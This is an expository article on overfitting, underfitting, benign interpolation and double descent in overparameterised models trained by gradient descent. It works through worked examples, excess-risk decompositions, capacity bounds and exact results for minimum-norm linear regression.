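# Overfitting and underfitting in overparameterised models trained by gradient descent

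## Training error, test error and the ways a model can fail

A model overfits when it learns features peculiar to its training examples and so predicts new examples worse. It underfits when it misses a pattern it should have captured. Many neural networks have far more adjustable parameters than training examples and still predict new examples well. The long-standing textbook account, in which a model with too few parameters underfits and one with too many overfits, describes these networks poorly.

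An overparameterised model can usually match its training data exactly in infinitely many ways, some of which predict new data well and others terribly. Its error on new data therefore depends on which of these solutions training reaches. Training nearly always uses some form of gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on training examples. The result also depends on whether those steps reuse examples or use each one only once.

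### A three-point example

Supervised learning uses training pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$ to look for a function $f$ whose prediction $f(x)$ is close to $y$ on new pairs. The usual assumption, which Belkin (2021) adopts throughout *Fit without fear*, is that training pairs and future pairs are independent draws from the same unknown distribution.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and labels follow $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Here $\varepsilon$ is label noise, the part of the label that no function of $x$ can predict. For easy arithmetic, take three training inputs at −1, 0 and 1, with noise of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The training labels are then −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5.

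With squared loss, the training error (or empirical risk) of a predictor on $n$ examples is

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

and its test error (or population risk) is the expected loss on a new pair,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big].$$

Computing $R$ requires knowing the distribution, so experimenters estimate it on held-out examples. The best possible error $R^*$, also called the Bayes risk, is the lowest test error any function can reach. Here the best function is $f^*(x)=x$ and $R^*=0.25$, all of it due to noise. The excess risk of a function $f$ is $R(f)-R^*$, and its generalisation gap is $R(f)-\hat R(f)$.

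Four predictors, each a least-squares fit to the same three points within its own family, come out as follows. (The cubic is one of many that fit equally well.)

| Predictor | Parameters | Training error | Test error | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: $1/6$ | 1 | 0.889 | 0.611 | −0.278 | 0.361 |
| Line: $x + 1/6$ | 2 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| Quadratic: $x^2 + x - 0.5$ | 3 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.117 |
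| Cubic: $10x^3 + x^2 - 9x - 0.5$ | 4 | 0 | 7.986 | 7.986 | 7.736 |

The constant has a negative gap because two of the three training inputs are at the extremes, where its error is largest. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) defines the gap as an absolute value, which discards the sign.

For the last two rows, the gap equals the test error and cannot fall below 0.25, however much data one collects. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that, in general, a perfect fit to noisy labels has a gap at least as large as the noise level. Excess risk is therefore a better measure of such a predictor than the gap, which can be large even when the predictor is good.

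### Interpolation and overfitting

The quadratic and the cubic are interpolating predictors, meaning that they match every training label exactly, noisy ones included. A quadratic has three coefficients to satisfy three equations, so only one quadratic does it. A cubic has a coefficient to spare. Since $x^3-x$ is zero at −1, 0 and 1, the function

$$x^2 + x - 0.5 + c\,(x^3-x)$$

fits the data perfectly for every value of $c$. That makes the cubic family an overparameterised model: it has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly in many different ways. The model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, three parameters in this case, is the interpolation threshold. Training error is zero whatever $c$ is, while test error is about $0.367 + 0.076c^2$. The table's cubic has $c=10$.

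A model that interpolates its training data need not overfit, because overfitting concerns error on new data. Belkin quotes a popular textbook that conflates the two: "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". This is true of the quadratic, which has an excess risk of 0.117, compared with the line's 0.028, because it fits the noise. But a function that equals $x$ everywhere except for three extremely narrow spikes that reach the training labels also interpolates, and narrowing the spikes brings its test error as close to 0.25 as one likes.

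Overfitting can also occur without interpolation, and even without noise. In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta (2020) derived the test error of linear regression and of a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. As the number of parameters increases toward the interpolation threshold, the fit becomes very sensitive to the particular training sample, and test error rises sharply before training error reaches zero. They also showed that a model unable to express the whole pattern can overfit noiseless labels, because the part it cannot express affects the fit as noise would.

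### How much can a given number of parameters fit?

The number of parameters is a useful guide to what a linear model can fit, including a polynomial, which is linear in its coefficients. With at least as many parameters as training examples, such a model can generally fit any labels. For other models, the parameter count can overstate or understate what the model can fit.

A model with only one parameter can fit arbitrarily many data points. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family $\sin(\alpha x)$. Any number of inputs can be placed so that, for every possible labelling, some value of $\alpha$ gives the sine the right sign at all of them. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) goes further and fits arbitrary datasets with a single number, but that number may have tens of thousands of digits, which encode the data.

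In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that standard optimisers often fitted far fewer examples than the network had parameters. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it reached 100% training accuracy, started again from scratch on a larger one, continuing until it failed. They also checked that each run had settled at a minimum, so that a failure did not just reflect stopping too soon. The number of examples fitted depended on more than the network's size. Convolutional networks (the type built for images) could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but considerably fewer images with random labels. Stochastic gradient descent fitted more examples than full-batch gradient descent on the same architecture.

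Another approach is to measure how many bits a model can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which can only be memorised, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and a different family of transformers, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. This more than fourfold difference suggests that bits per parameter depends on the whole setup and is not a universal constant.

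Large language models need not be overparameterised relative to their training text, even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At that rate the model could store only about 3.6 gigabytes, so it could not interpolate the text.

### Three update rules

Write $\theta$ for the vector of parameters, $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ for the step size. Full-batch gradient descent uses all $n$ training examples at every step:

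$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example per step. In multi-pass SGD the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell_{i_t}(\theta_t),$$

where the index $i_t$ runs through all $n$ examples in shuffled order, then through all of them again. Each full visit is an epoch, so after $K$ epochs there have been $nK$ steps and every example has supplied $K$ gradients. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, treat both the version that keeps one shuffled order throughout and the version that reshuffles every epoch. They separate these from with-replacement SGD, which picks an example at random at each step, so that some examples come up twice before others have come up once.

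One-pass SGD is the same rule with $i_t = t$, stopped at $t=n$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell_{t}(\theta_t), \qquad t = 1,\dots,n.$$

During the first epoch, each gradient comes from an example that has not influenced the current $\theta_t$, so on average it equals the gradient of the test error. This no longer holds from the second epoch onward, because $\theta_t$ already depends on the example. Practitioners usually average the gradient over a small batch of examples, but the same distinction between fresh and reused data applies.

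The three-point example shows the practical difference. Fit a line $a+bx$ starting from $a=b=0$, with $\eta=0.1$, taking the examples from left to right:

- The example at −1 moves $(a,b)$ to (−0.1, 0.1).
- The example at 0 moves it to (−0.18, 0.1).
- The example at 1 moves it to (0.136, 0.416).

One-pass SGD ends there, with a slope well below the true value of 1, a training error of 0.451 and a test error of 0.382. Full-batch gradient descent, run for many steps on the same three points, converges to the line $x+1/6$, which has a test error of 0.278. With more epochs, SGD would also end up close to that line.

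### Two kinds of underfitting and four outcomes

The one-pass line and the constant in the table both underfit, for different reasons. A constant cannot fit a sloped function however long it is trained, so fixing the underfitting requires a richer model. The line underfits because training stopped before it got close to the true function, which is itself a line.

Underfitting caused by poor optimisation rather than limited capacity can be hard to recognise in a large network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on the ImageNet dataset. The deeper network had higher training error throughout training, even though it could represent every function the shallower one could. From its training error alone, it looked too weak to fit the data. With shortcut connections around the layers, which added no parameters, the 34-layer network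 reached much lower training error.

Training error and test error can each be low or high, and all four combinations occur. Training error is low if it is close to the error of the best fit the model could achieve on the training examples, and test error is low if it is close to $R^*$.

| | Low test error | High test error |
|---|---|---|
| Low training error | An image classifier that fits its correctly labelled training set | The same network fitted to randomly assigned labels |
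| High training error | One-pass SGD on certain convex problems | A constant fitted to sloping data |

The top row comes from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues review. The bottom-left cell is less familiar, but a mild form of it appears whenever labels are noisy. For example, the true function $f^*(x)=x$ has a training error of 0.25 on the three points, while the quadratic, a worse predictor, has zero. Koren and colleagues proved that a much stronger form is possible, in which one-pass SGD reaches near-optimal test error while its training error stays far above the best achievable. They named this benign underfitting.

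### Where the excess risk comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split excess risk into three parts, one for each thing that can go wrong. Let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the predictor with the lowest test error in the model family $\mathcal F$, $f_n$ the one with the lowest training error, and $\tilde f_n$ the one that training actually returns. Then

$$R(\tilde f_n)-R^* = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F})-R^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

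The identity holds for a single training set as well as for the average over random training sets. For the one-pass line, approximation error is zero because the true function is a line. Estimation error is 0.028, from having only three noisy points, and optimisation error is 0.104, from stopping after three steps. For the constant, approximation error alone is 0.333.

Optimisation error in this sense can be negative. If a training run on the quadratics stopped at the line $x+1/6$, its test error would be 0.089 lower than that of the exact minimiser of training error. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, instead define optimisation error as the amount by which the model's training error exceeds the minimum. This amount is never negative, and they obtain an upper bound on excess risk rather than an exact split.

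Both versions have problems when the model is overparameterised. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that $f_n$ is unique, but every cubic of the form given earlier minimises training error, so the "estimation error" can be 0.117, 7.736 or higher, depending on $c$. The bound that Jiao and colleagues give includes the largest difference between training and test error in the family, which is at least the noise level if the family includes an interpolating predictor. One remedy they review is to limit the size of the weights instead of their number, which can keep the bounds informative for networks of any width.

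Even with those reservations, the split is a good guide to which remedy can help with which failure. Adding parameters to a model family while keeping its existing functions can lower approximation error and never raises it. In the classical account, adding parameters also raises estimation error, though this becomes doubtful past the interpolation threshold. Extra parameters can make optimisation easier or harder. More data reduces estimation error but does not change approximation error. More training steps affect only the optimisation error.

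Limited computing time also forces a trade-off between using more data and taking more steps. Bottou and Bousquet observe that when examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can reduce the optimisation term to almost zero, so the other two terms determine the result. When computing time is the limit, it can be better to optimise less precisely and process more examples. In their analysis, SGD gave the best test error despite being among the worst methods at minimising training error. One-pass SGD with one example per step takes exactly $n$ steps on $n$ examples, so more steps require more data.

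## Does having more parameters than data cause overfitting?

The textbook argument against very large models has three premises:

1. A model with more parameters than training examples can fit any labels, including pure noise.
2. Training will use that freedom to fit the noise in the data.
3. A predictor that fits noise exactly predicts new data badly.

The argument implies that a model should have fewer parameters than examples, or at least a penalty to constrain it. Its relevance depends on whether its premises hold for the predictors that training actually returns. In the three-point example, the cubic with $c=10$ behaves as the argument predicts. The function with three narrow spikes does not, but no ordinary training procedure would produce it.

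Fitting a linear model to $n$ labels means solving $n$ linear equations, which is generally possible if the model has at least $n$ weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) proves a similar result for neural networks: a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct $d$-dimensional inputs. The proof projects the inputs onto a single direction, so that each becomes a distinct number, and sorts them. It then gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just below that input's number. Each unit outputs zero for all smaller inputs, so the output weights can be chosen in increasing order of input, each fitting the next label without changing the earlier predictions. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 103,072 weights are enough.

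### What capacity theorems guarantee

The formal backing for the classical argument comes from uniform convergence. Training error is a biased guide to test error, because training picks the predictor that makes it low. Uniform convergence gets round this by bounding the gap for every predictor in the family $\mathcal F$ at once:

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|R(f)-\hat R(f)\big|\le\epsilon .$$

If this holds, it does not matter which predictor training selects. Its test error is at most $\epsilon$ above its training error.

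How small $\epsilon$ can be depends on the family's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. One measure is the Rademacher complexity. Give each training input a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, find the predictor in the family that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many random labellings:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

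Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of predictors can fit random labels. For predictors that output +1 or −1, a value near 0 means that the family can hardly fit random labels, and a value of 1 means that it can fit every labelling. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, review a theorem that relates this measure to the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap across the family lies between roughly half and twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

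Another measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If a family has VC dimension $d_{VC}$, the classifier with the lowest error on $n$ training examples has a test error within about $\sqrt{d_{VC}/n}$ of the best in the family, for any data distribution. For standard neural networks, $d_{VC}$ grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. The guarantee is therefore useful only when there are many more examples than parameters.

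None of this proves that a very large family must fail. The matching lower bound concerns only the worst case. For every method of choosing a predictor from the family, some distribution exists on which the method's excess error is of order $\sqrt{d_{VC}/n}$, but that distribution may look nothing like a collection of photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude only that a learning algorithm needs a simple model class to have a guarantee of good generalisation. An algorithm without that guarantee may still generalise well.

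### The random-label experiment

Gradient descent may not find an exact fit even when the network can represent one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does, in the experiment that gave the top row of the earlier table of four outcomes. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. The labels then had no relation to the images, so a network could lower its training error only by memorising. They left the architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged.

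The networks in the table used no explicit regularisation, such as weight penalties or training on randomly altered copies of the images. All four reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
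| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels fitted those labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Explicit regularisation did not reliably prevent such fits. With a penalty on the squared weights, Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy, which is about what guessing would give.

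These networks can therefore fit noise, and they do, at least when training makes many passes over the data. Training that uses each example only once cannot fit noise in this way. Later experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues showed that the networks' capacity to fit noise has limits.

The experiment showed that capacity bounds are uninformative for these networks. A capacity bound has to cover every predictor in the family, including those that memorise random labels. If a family can fit nearly any labelling, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1, so the bound on the error rate is about 1, which every classifier satisfies.

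Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels, and the networks still fitted the whole training set at every fraction they tried. This result gives a rough idea of how loose the bounds must be. Suppose half the labels are randomised. Measured against the true labels, the trained network's error is 0% on the roughly 25,000 images with untouched labels and about 90% on the rest. Its test error must therefore differ from one of those two figures by at least 45 percentage points. Either half could have served as the training sample, so any bound that covers the whole family must allow a gap of at least 45 points for samples of that size. The Inception network's actual gap with true labels was about 14 points.

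These results do not show that overfitting is harmless. The true labels of CIFAR-10 contain few errors, so a network that fits them exactly has little noise to fit. As the experimenters corrupted more labels, test error rose steadily toward 90%. Part of that increase comes from losing correct labels and part from fitting wrong ones, and the experiment does not separate the two. On ImageNet with true labels and no regularisation, test accuracy reached 63.16% during training but fell to 59.80% by the end. These experiments do rule out the idea that such networks generalise well because they are too limited to memorise. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, optimisation also succeeds on random labels, so a proof that training converges may not help explain generalisation.

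Having more parameters than examples does not by itself rule out a generalisation guarantee, because bounds based on the size of the weights can remain informative. Bartlett and colleagues give an example for networks with one hidden layer, a bounded activation function and $d$ inputs between −1 and 1. If the absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to at most $B$, and those out of the hidden layer sum to at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most $B\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ for any number of hidden units. With $d=784$, $n=50{,}000$ and $B=10$, the bound is 0.17.

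Interpolating noisy labels rules out a guarantee of this type. The bounds hold for any distribution of inputs, so they must also hold when the test inputs are the training inputs with newly drawn labels. On those inputs, an interpolating predictor repeats the old noise, so under squared loss its excess risk equals the noise variance, however large $n$ is. The bounds therefore can never fall below the noise variance. Determining whether fitting noise leads to bad predictions on new inputs requires a calculation that accounts for the distribution of inputs.

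### An exact calculation for linear regression

Suppose each example has $p$ inputs, all independent standard normal variables, and labels follow $y = x^\top\beta+\varepsilon$ with noise variance $s^2$. These inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. Real features rarely are, as *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) notes, but the assumption simplifies the mathematics. The excess risk of an estimate $\hat\beta$ is then $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$.

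A linear model with fewer parameters $p$ than training examples $n$ has one least-squares fit. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many parameter vectors fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent started at zero reaches the shortest of them, called the minimum-norm interpolator. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the expected error for every $n$ and $p$, using this interpolator when $p > n$.

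When there are fewer parameters than examples, the error of the fit is $\hat\beta-\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$, which comes entirely from noise. Its expected squared length is $s^2$ times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Each diagonal entry corresponds to one feature and equals $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the length of the part of that feature's column that the other $p-1$ columns cannot reproduce. The column has $n$ random entries and the other columns span $p-1$ dimensions, so $r^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-p+1$ degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom has mean $1/(k-2)$, so each diagonal entry has mean $1/(n-p-1)$. Summing the $p$ entries gives an expected squared error of $s^2p/(n-p-1)$.

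When there are more parameters than examples, the fit is $\hat\beta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(X\beta+\varepsilon)$, which always lies in the $n$-dimensional space that the training inputs span. The fit therefore misses the part of $\beta$ outside that space. Because the space is oriented at random, the missing part has expected squared length $(1-n/p)\|\beta\|^2$. The noise adds a second error at right angles to the first. The same chi-squared argument, with rows in place of columns, gives the expected squared length of this second error as $s^2n/(p-n-1)$.

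The expected excess risk is therefore

$$
\begin{cases}
s^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p<n-1,\\[2ex]
\Big(1-\dfrac np\Big)\|\beta\|^2+s^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p>n+1,
\end{cases}
$$

and it is infinite for $p$ from $n-1$ to $n+1$. In the table, $n=100$ and the signal is five times as strong as the noise, so that $\|\beta\|^2=5s^2$. All errors are in multiples of $s^2$. The last column is for ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\hat\beta\|^2$ to the training error. It uses the best possible $\lambda$ and the large-sample limit for the same ratio of $p$ to $n$.

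| Parameters $p$ | Noise term | Share of signal lost | Total excess risk | With tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.59 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% | 11.6 | 1.98 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% | 3.51 | 3.11 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 90% | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Noise does the most harm when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, and the harm shrinks as parameters are added beyond that point. With 100 training examples and $p=110$, only a small part of each input is not shared with the other 99, so fitting its noise takes very large coefficients. At $p=1000$, each input has a large part that the others do not share, spread over hundreds of directions. The exact fit with the smallest norm spreads the noise thinly over those directions, and a new input barely overlaps with any of them, so the noise has little effect on its prediction.

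All three premises hold at $p=110$. At $p=1000$ the model still fits every noisy label exactly, but the noise adds only $0.11s^2$ to its error. Its predictions are poor mainly because it has lost 90% of the squared signal, and on average $\hat\beta$ is only a tenth of $\beta$. The extra parameters lead to underfitting here, even though training error is zero. Predicting zero for every input would give an excess risk of $5s^2$, only slightly worse than the 4.61 in the table.

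In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues showed that when inputs are isotropic and the model includes every relevant input, the lowest risk always occurs with fewer parameters than examples. If the signal is also no stronger than the noise, the minimum-norm interpolator never does better than predicting zero.

The formula also implies that more data can make predictions worse. With $p=100$ and the same signal strength, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 90 raises the excess risk from $3.5s^2$ to $10.5s^2$, because it brings the model closer to the interpolation threshold. Nakkiran examined this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019).

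The peak in excess risk near the threshold depends on fitting without a penalty, so model size alone does not cause it. With tuned ridge, the excess risk in the table rises gradually and has no peak. Hastie and colleagues proved that with isotropic inputs, tuned ridge beats the minimum-norm interpolator at every ratio of parameters to examples. They also proved that choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which tests on held-out examples, does as well in the limit as knowing the best value. They found a case in which the best penalty shrinks to zero and risk keeps falling as parameters are added. This case requires inputs that vary most along the directions that matter for the label.

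### When extra parameters carry information

In the table, the true function changes along with the model, because a signal of fixed strength is spread over more and more inputs. In practice, people usually enlarge a model to capture parts of a fixed pattern that a smaller one misses. Belkin and colleagues also covered this case. In one of their examples, the label depends on 100 inputs, but the model uses only $p$ of them, and the omitted inputs act as additional noise. There are 40 training examples, the squared signal is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04.

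If the $p$ inputs are a random selection, their formula gives a test error of 1.04 with no inputs, 1.26 with ten, infinity around 40, and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error, and it interpolates the training data. The result changes when the inputs are added in order of importance. If the squared coefficients fall off as $1/j^2$, about 14 inputs are then best, with a test error of 0.12, while using all 100 still gives 0.67. A large interpolating model can thus be the best choice when nobody knows which features are useful, but a smaller model can do much better if the useful features are known.

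The scale of the features can supply some of that knowledge. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fitted Legendre polynomials to samples of several one-variable functions. In their standard form, Legendre polynomials of higher degree are smaller on average, so they need larger coefficients. A minimum-norm fit therefore relies mainly on the low degrees. Test error depended heavily on choosing the right number of polynomials below the interpolation threshold, but well above it, any sufficiently large number worked.

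### Double descent in neural networks

A year before these exact results, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named the pattern double descent. Test error falls as a model grows, rises toward the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak through work from before 2018 on minimum-norm classifiers, including a theoretical analysis by Opper and colleagues and experiments by Duin on real data.

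The clearest of the 2018 experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and a network whose first layer was random and fixed. Test error peaked when the number of features matched the number of images, where the classifier had no predictive ability. As more features were added, the error fell below its earlier minimum. The length of the coefficient vector also peaked at 10,000 features and then declined, as in the linear calculation.

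Belkin and colleagues then trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten target outputs, so an exact fit has to satisfy 40,000 equations, and the threshold did appear near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. However, they started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one and each network above it from random weights, so the training method changed where the second descent began. When they used random starts throughout, the curve was noisier but still showed double descent.

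Counting equations does not reliably locate the threshold. By the same count, fitting ImageNet would require about a billion parameters. The Inception network that fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels was far smaller, probably because giving the right class the highest score is much easier than matching a thousand outputs exactly.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in 2019. In one experiment, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes, they trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels corrupted, for up to 4,000 epochs. They proposed defining capacity as the largest number of examples that the architecture, optimiser and training time together can fit almost perfectly. They hypothesised that test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. If so, training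 for longer can move a network past this threshold without adding parameters.

Later work has found that the peak matters in fewer circumstances. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that the 2019 experiments already showed the strongest peaks with added label noise and weaker ones with early stopping. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise raised the peak and moved it toward larger models, and that some networks had no peak at the threshold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. This is unsurprising for language models, since many are far too small to interpolate their training text.

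*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that double descent does not imply that a larger model is always better. It attributes the curve mainly to variance, the part of the error that depends on which training sample was drawn. In the linear example, variance is the noise term, which grows very large near the threshold and then declines, while bias, the lost signal, grows.

### Is the number of parameters the right measure?

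Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that several of the best-known double-descent curves combine two different ways of adding parameters. Their simplest case is the decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions called leaves and predicts one value in each. In one experiment in the 2018 paper, the model first grew by adding leaves to a single tree. Once the tree could grow no further, the model gained parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees.

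Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as leaves increased. With the number of leaves fixed, averaging more trees lowered the error and never raised it. The second descent in the original experiment began exactly where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees. By switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it.

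Curth and colleagues found that adding features to a linear regression has a different effect once the number of features $p$ exceeds the number of data points $n$. When $p>n$, the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step condenses the $p$ features into $n$ combinations without using the labels, and the second fits one coefficient to each combination by ordinary least squares. Up to $p=n$, every new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Past that point, the number of fitted coefficients stays at $n$, and new features only improve the combinations. By controlling the number of combinations directly, Curth and colleagues produced test-error peaks away from $p=n$, curves with several peaks, and second descents in models that never interpolated.

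Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters instead. In all the models they study, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$. The effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of $\sum_i w_i(x)^2$ over a chosen set of inputs. For ordinary least squares, this equals $p$ at the training inputs but can differ considerably from $p$ at new inputs. When they plotted test error against the count at new inputs, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

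Their analysis also helps explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent for so long. Much of the classical theory concerned a model's error on new labels for its training inputs, and this error is the same for all interpolating predictors, regardless of their number of parameters.

In the isotropic example, the effective number of parameters at new inputs is $n$ times the noise term in units of $s^2$. For models with 50, 90, 110, 200 and 1000 parameters, that is about 102, 1000, 1111, 101 and 11. By this measure the model with 1000 parameters is by far the simplest, consistent with its tendency to underfit. One weakness of the proposal is that the effective count nearly restates the noise term, because the sum of squared weights is exactly the factor by which label noise enters the prediction. The count shows that the large model is insensitive to noise, but explaining why still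 requires the geometry of the inputs and the choice of the shortest fit.

Curth and colleagues deliberately left neural networks out of their argument, and it is unclear whether widening a network also combines two kinds of growth. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) suggests a different measure for networks, based on how far the trained model can be compressed. Among networks that fit the training data about equally well, the larger ones can be more compressible. Error bounds based on compressed size can therefore follow the second descent, unlike bounds based on the number of parameters.

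## When fitting noisy labels exactly does no harm

In the isotropic example, fitting the noise in 100 labels added almost no prediction error to the model with 1,000 parameters, but the model lost 90% of the squared signal. To predict well, an interpolating predictor has to keep the signal and make the noise harmless, and some predictors provably do both.

### A smooth part and a spiky part

In every such case that Bartlett and colleagues review in their 2021 survey, the fitted function is a sum, $\hat f=\hat f_0+\Delta$. The simple part $\hat f_0$ is useful for prediction but does not fit the training labels exactly. The spiky part $\Delta$ equals the difference between the label and $\hat f_0$ at each training input and is close to zero almost everywhere else, as in the three-point example with narrow spikes.

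Kernel smoothing can produce such a function. It predicts a weighted average of the labels of the training inputs within some distance $h$ of the new input. Let each label's weight be $u^{-a}$, where $u$ is the distance between its input and the new input, divided by $h$, and $a$ lies between 0 and half the input dimension. The weight grows without limit as $u$ approaches 0, so at a training input the average equals that input's own label.

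These spikes can be extremely narrow. With one-dimensional inputs, $a=1/4$, and 1,000 other training inputs at evenly spaced distances up to $h$, the weights of those other inputs sum to about 1,333. A single label therefore makes up at least half of the prediction only where $u^{-1/4}$ reaches 1,333, which is within about $3\times10^{-13}\,h$ of its input. Almost everywhere else, the prediction is close to an ordinary average in which the noise largely cancels. The survey cites a proof by Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov that, with a suitable $h$, this method's error shrinks at the best possible rate for functions of a given smoothness. Training error can't be used to choose $h$, because it is zero for every value.

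A similar contrast appears in classification. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five methods that fitted 4,096 noisy labels almost perfectly. The label depended on one feature with eight values, and 16 further binary features were irrelevant. Nikolaou proved that every interpolating classifier stores the same amount of label noise, here about 2,400 bits. Yet excess risk ranged from 0.001 to 0.131, because the methods differ in how much the stored noise affects predictions on new inputs. A full-depth decision tree did worst, and a random forest reached 0.005. The best method, which Nikolaou built for the purpose, looks up the stored label if the input was in the training set and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the useful feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of new inputs match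 a training example.

### Weak directions act as a ridge penalty

Minimum-norm linear regression can split in much the same way, though it has no explicit spikes. Each input can be described by its principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original input variables, ordered by variance $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$. We call the first $k$ directions strong and the rest weak, and write $\tau=\sum_{i>k}v_i$ for the total variance of the weak ones.

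Suppose there are far more weak directions than examples, all with similar variances. The weak parts of the training inputs then have squared lengths close to $\tau$ and are nearly at right angles to one another. If the strong coefficients $\beta_s$ leave residuals $r=y-X_s\beta_s$, the shortest weak coefficients that fit those residuals are about $X_w^\top r/\tau$, with squared length $\|r\|^2/\tau$. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore comes close to minimising

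$$\|\beta_s\|^2+\frac{1}{\tau}\|y-X_s\beta_s\|^2 .$$

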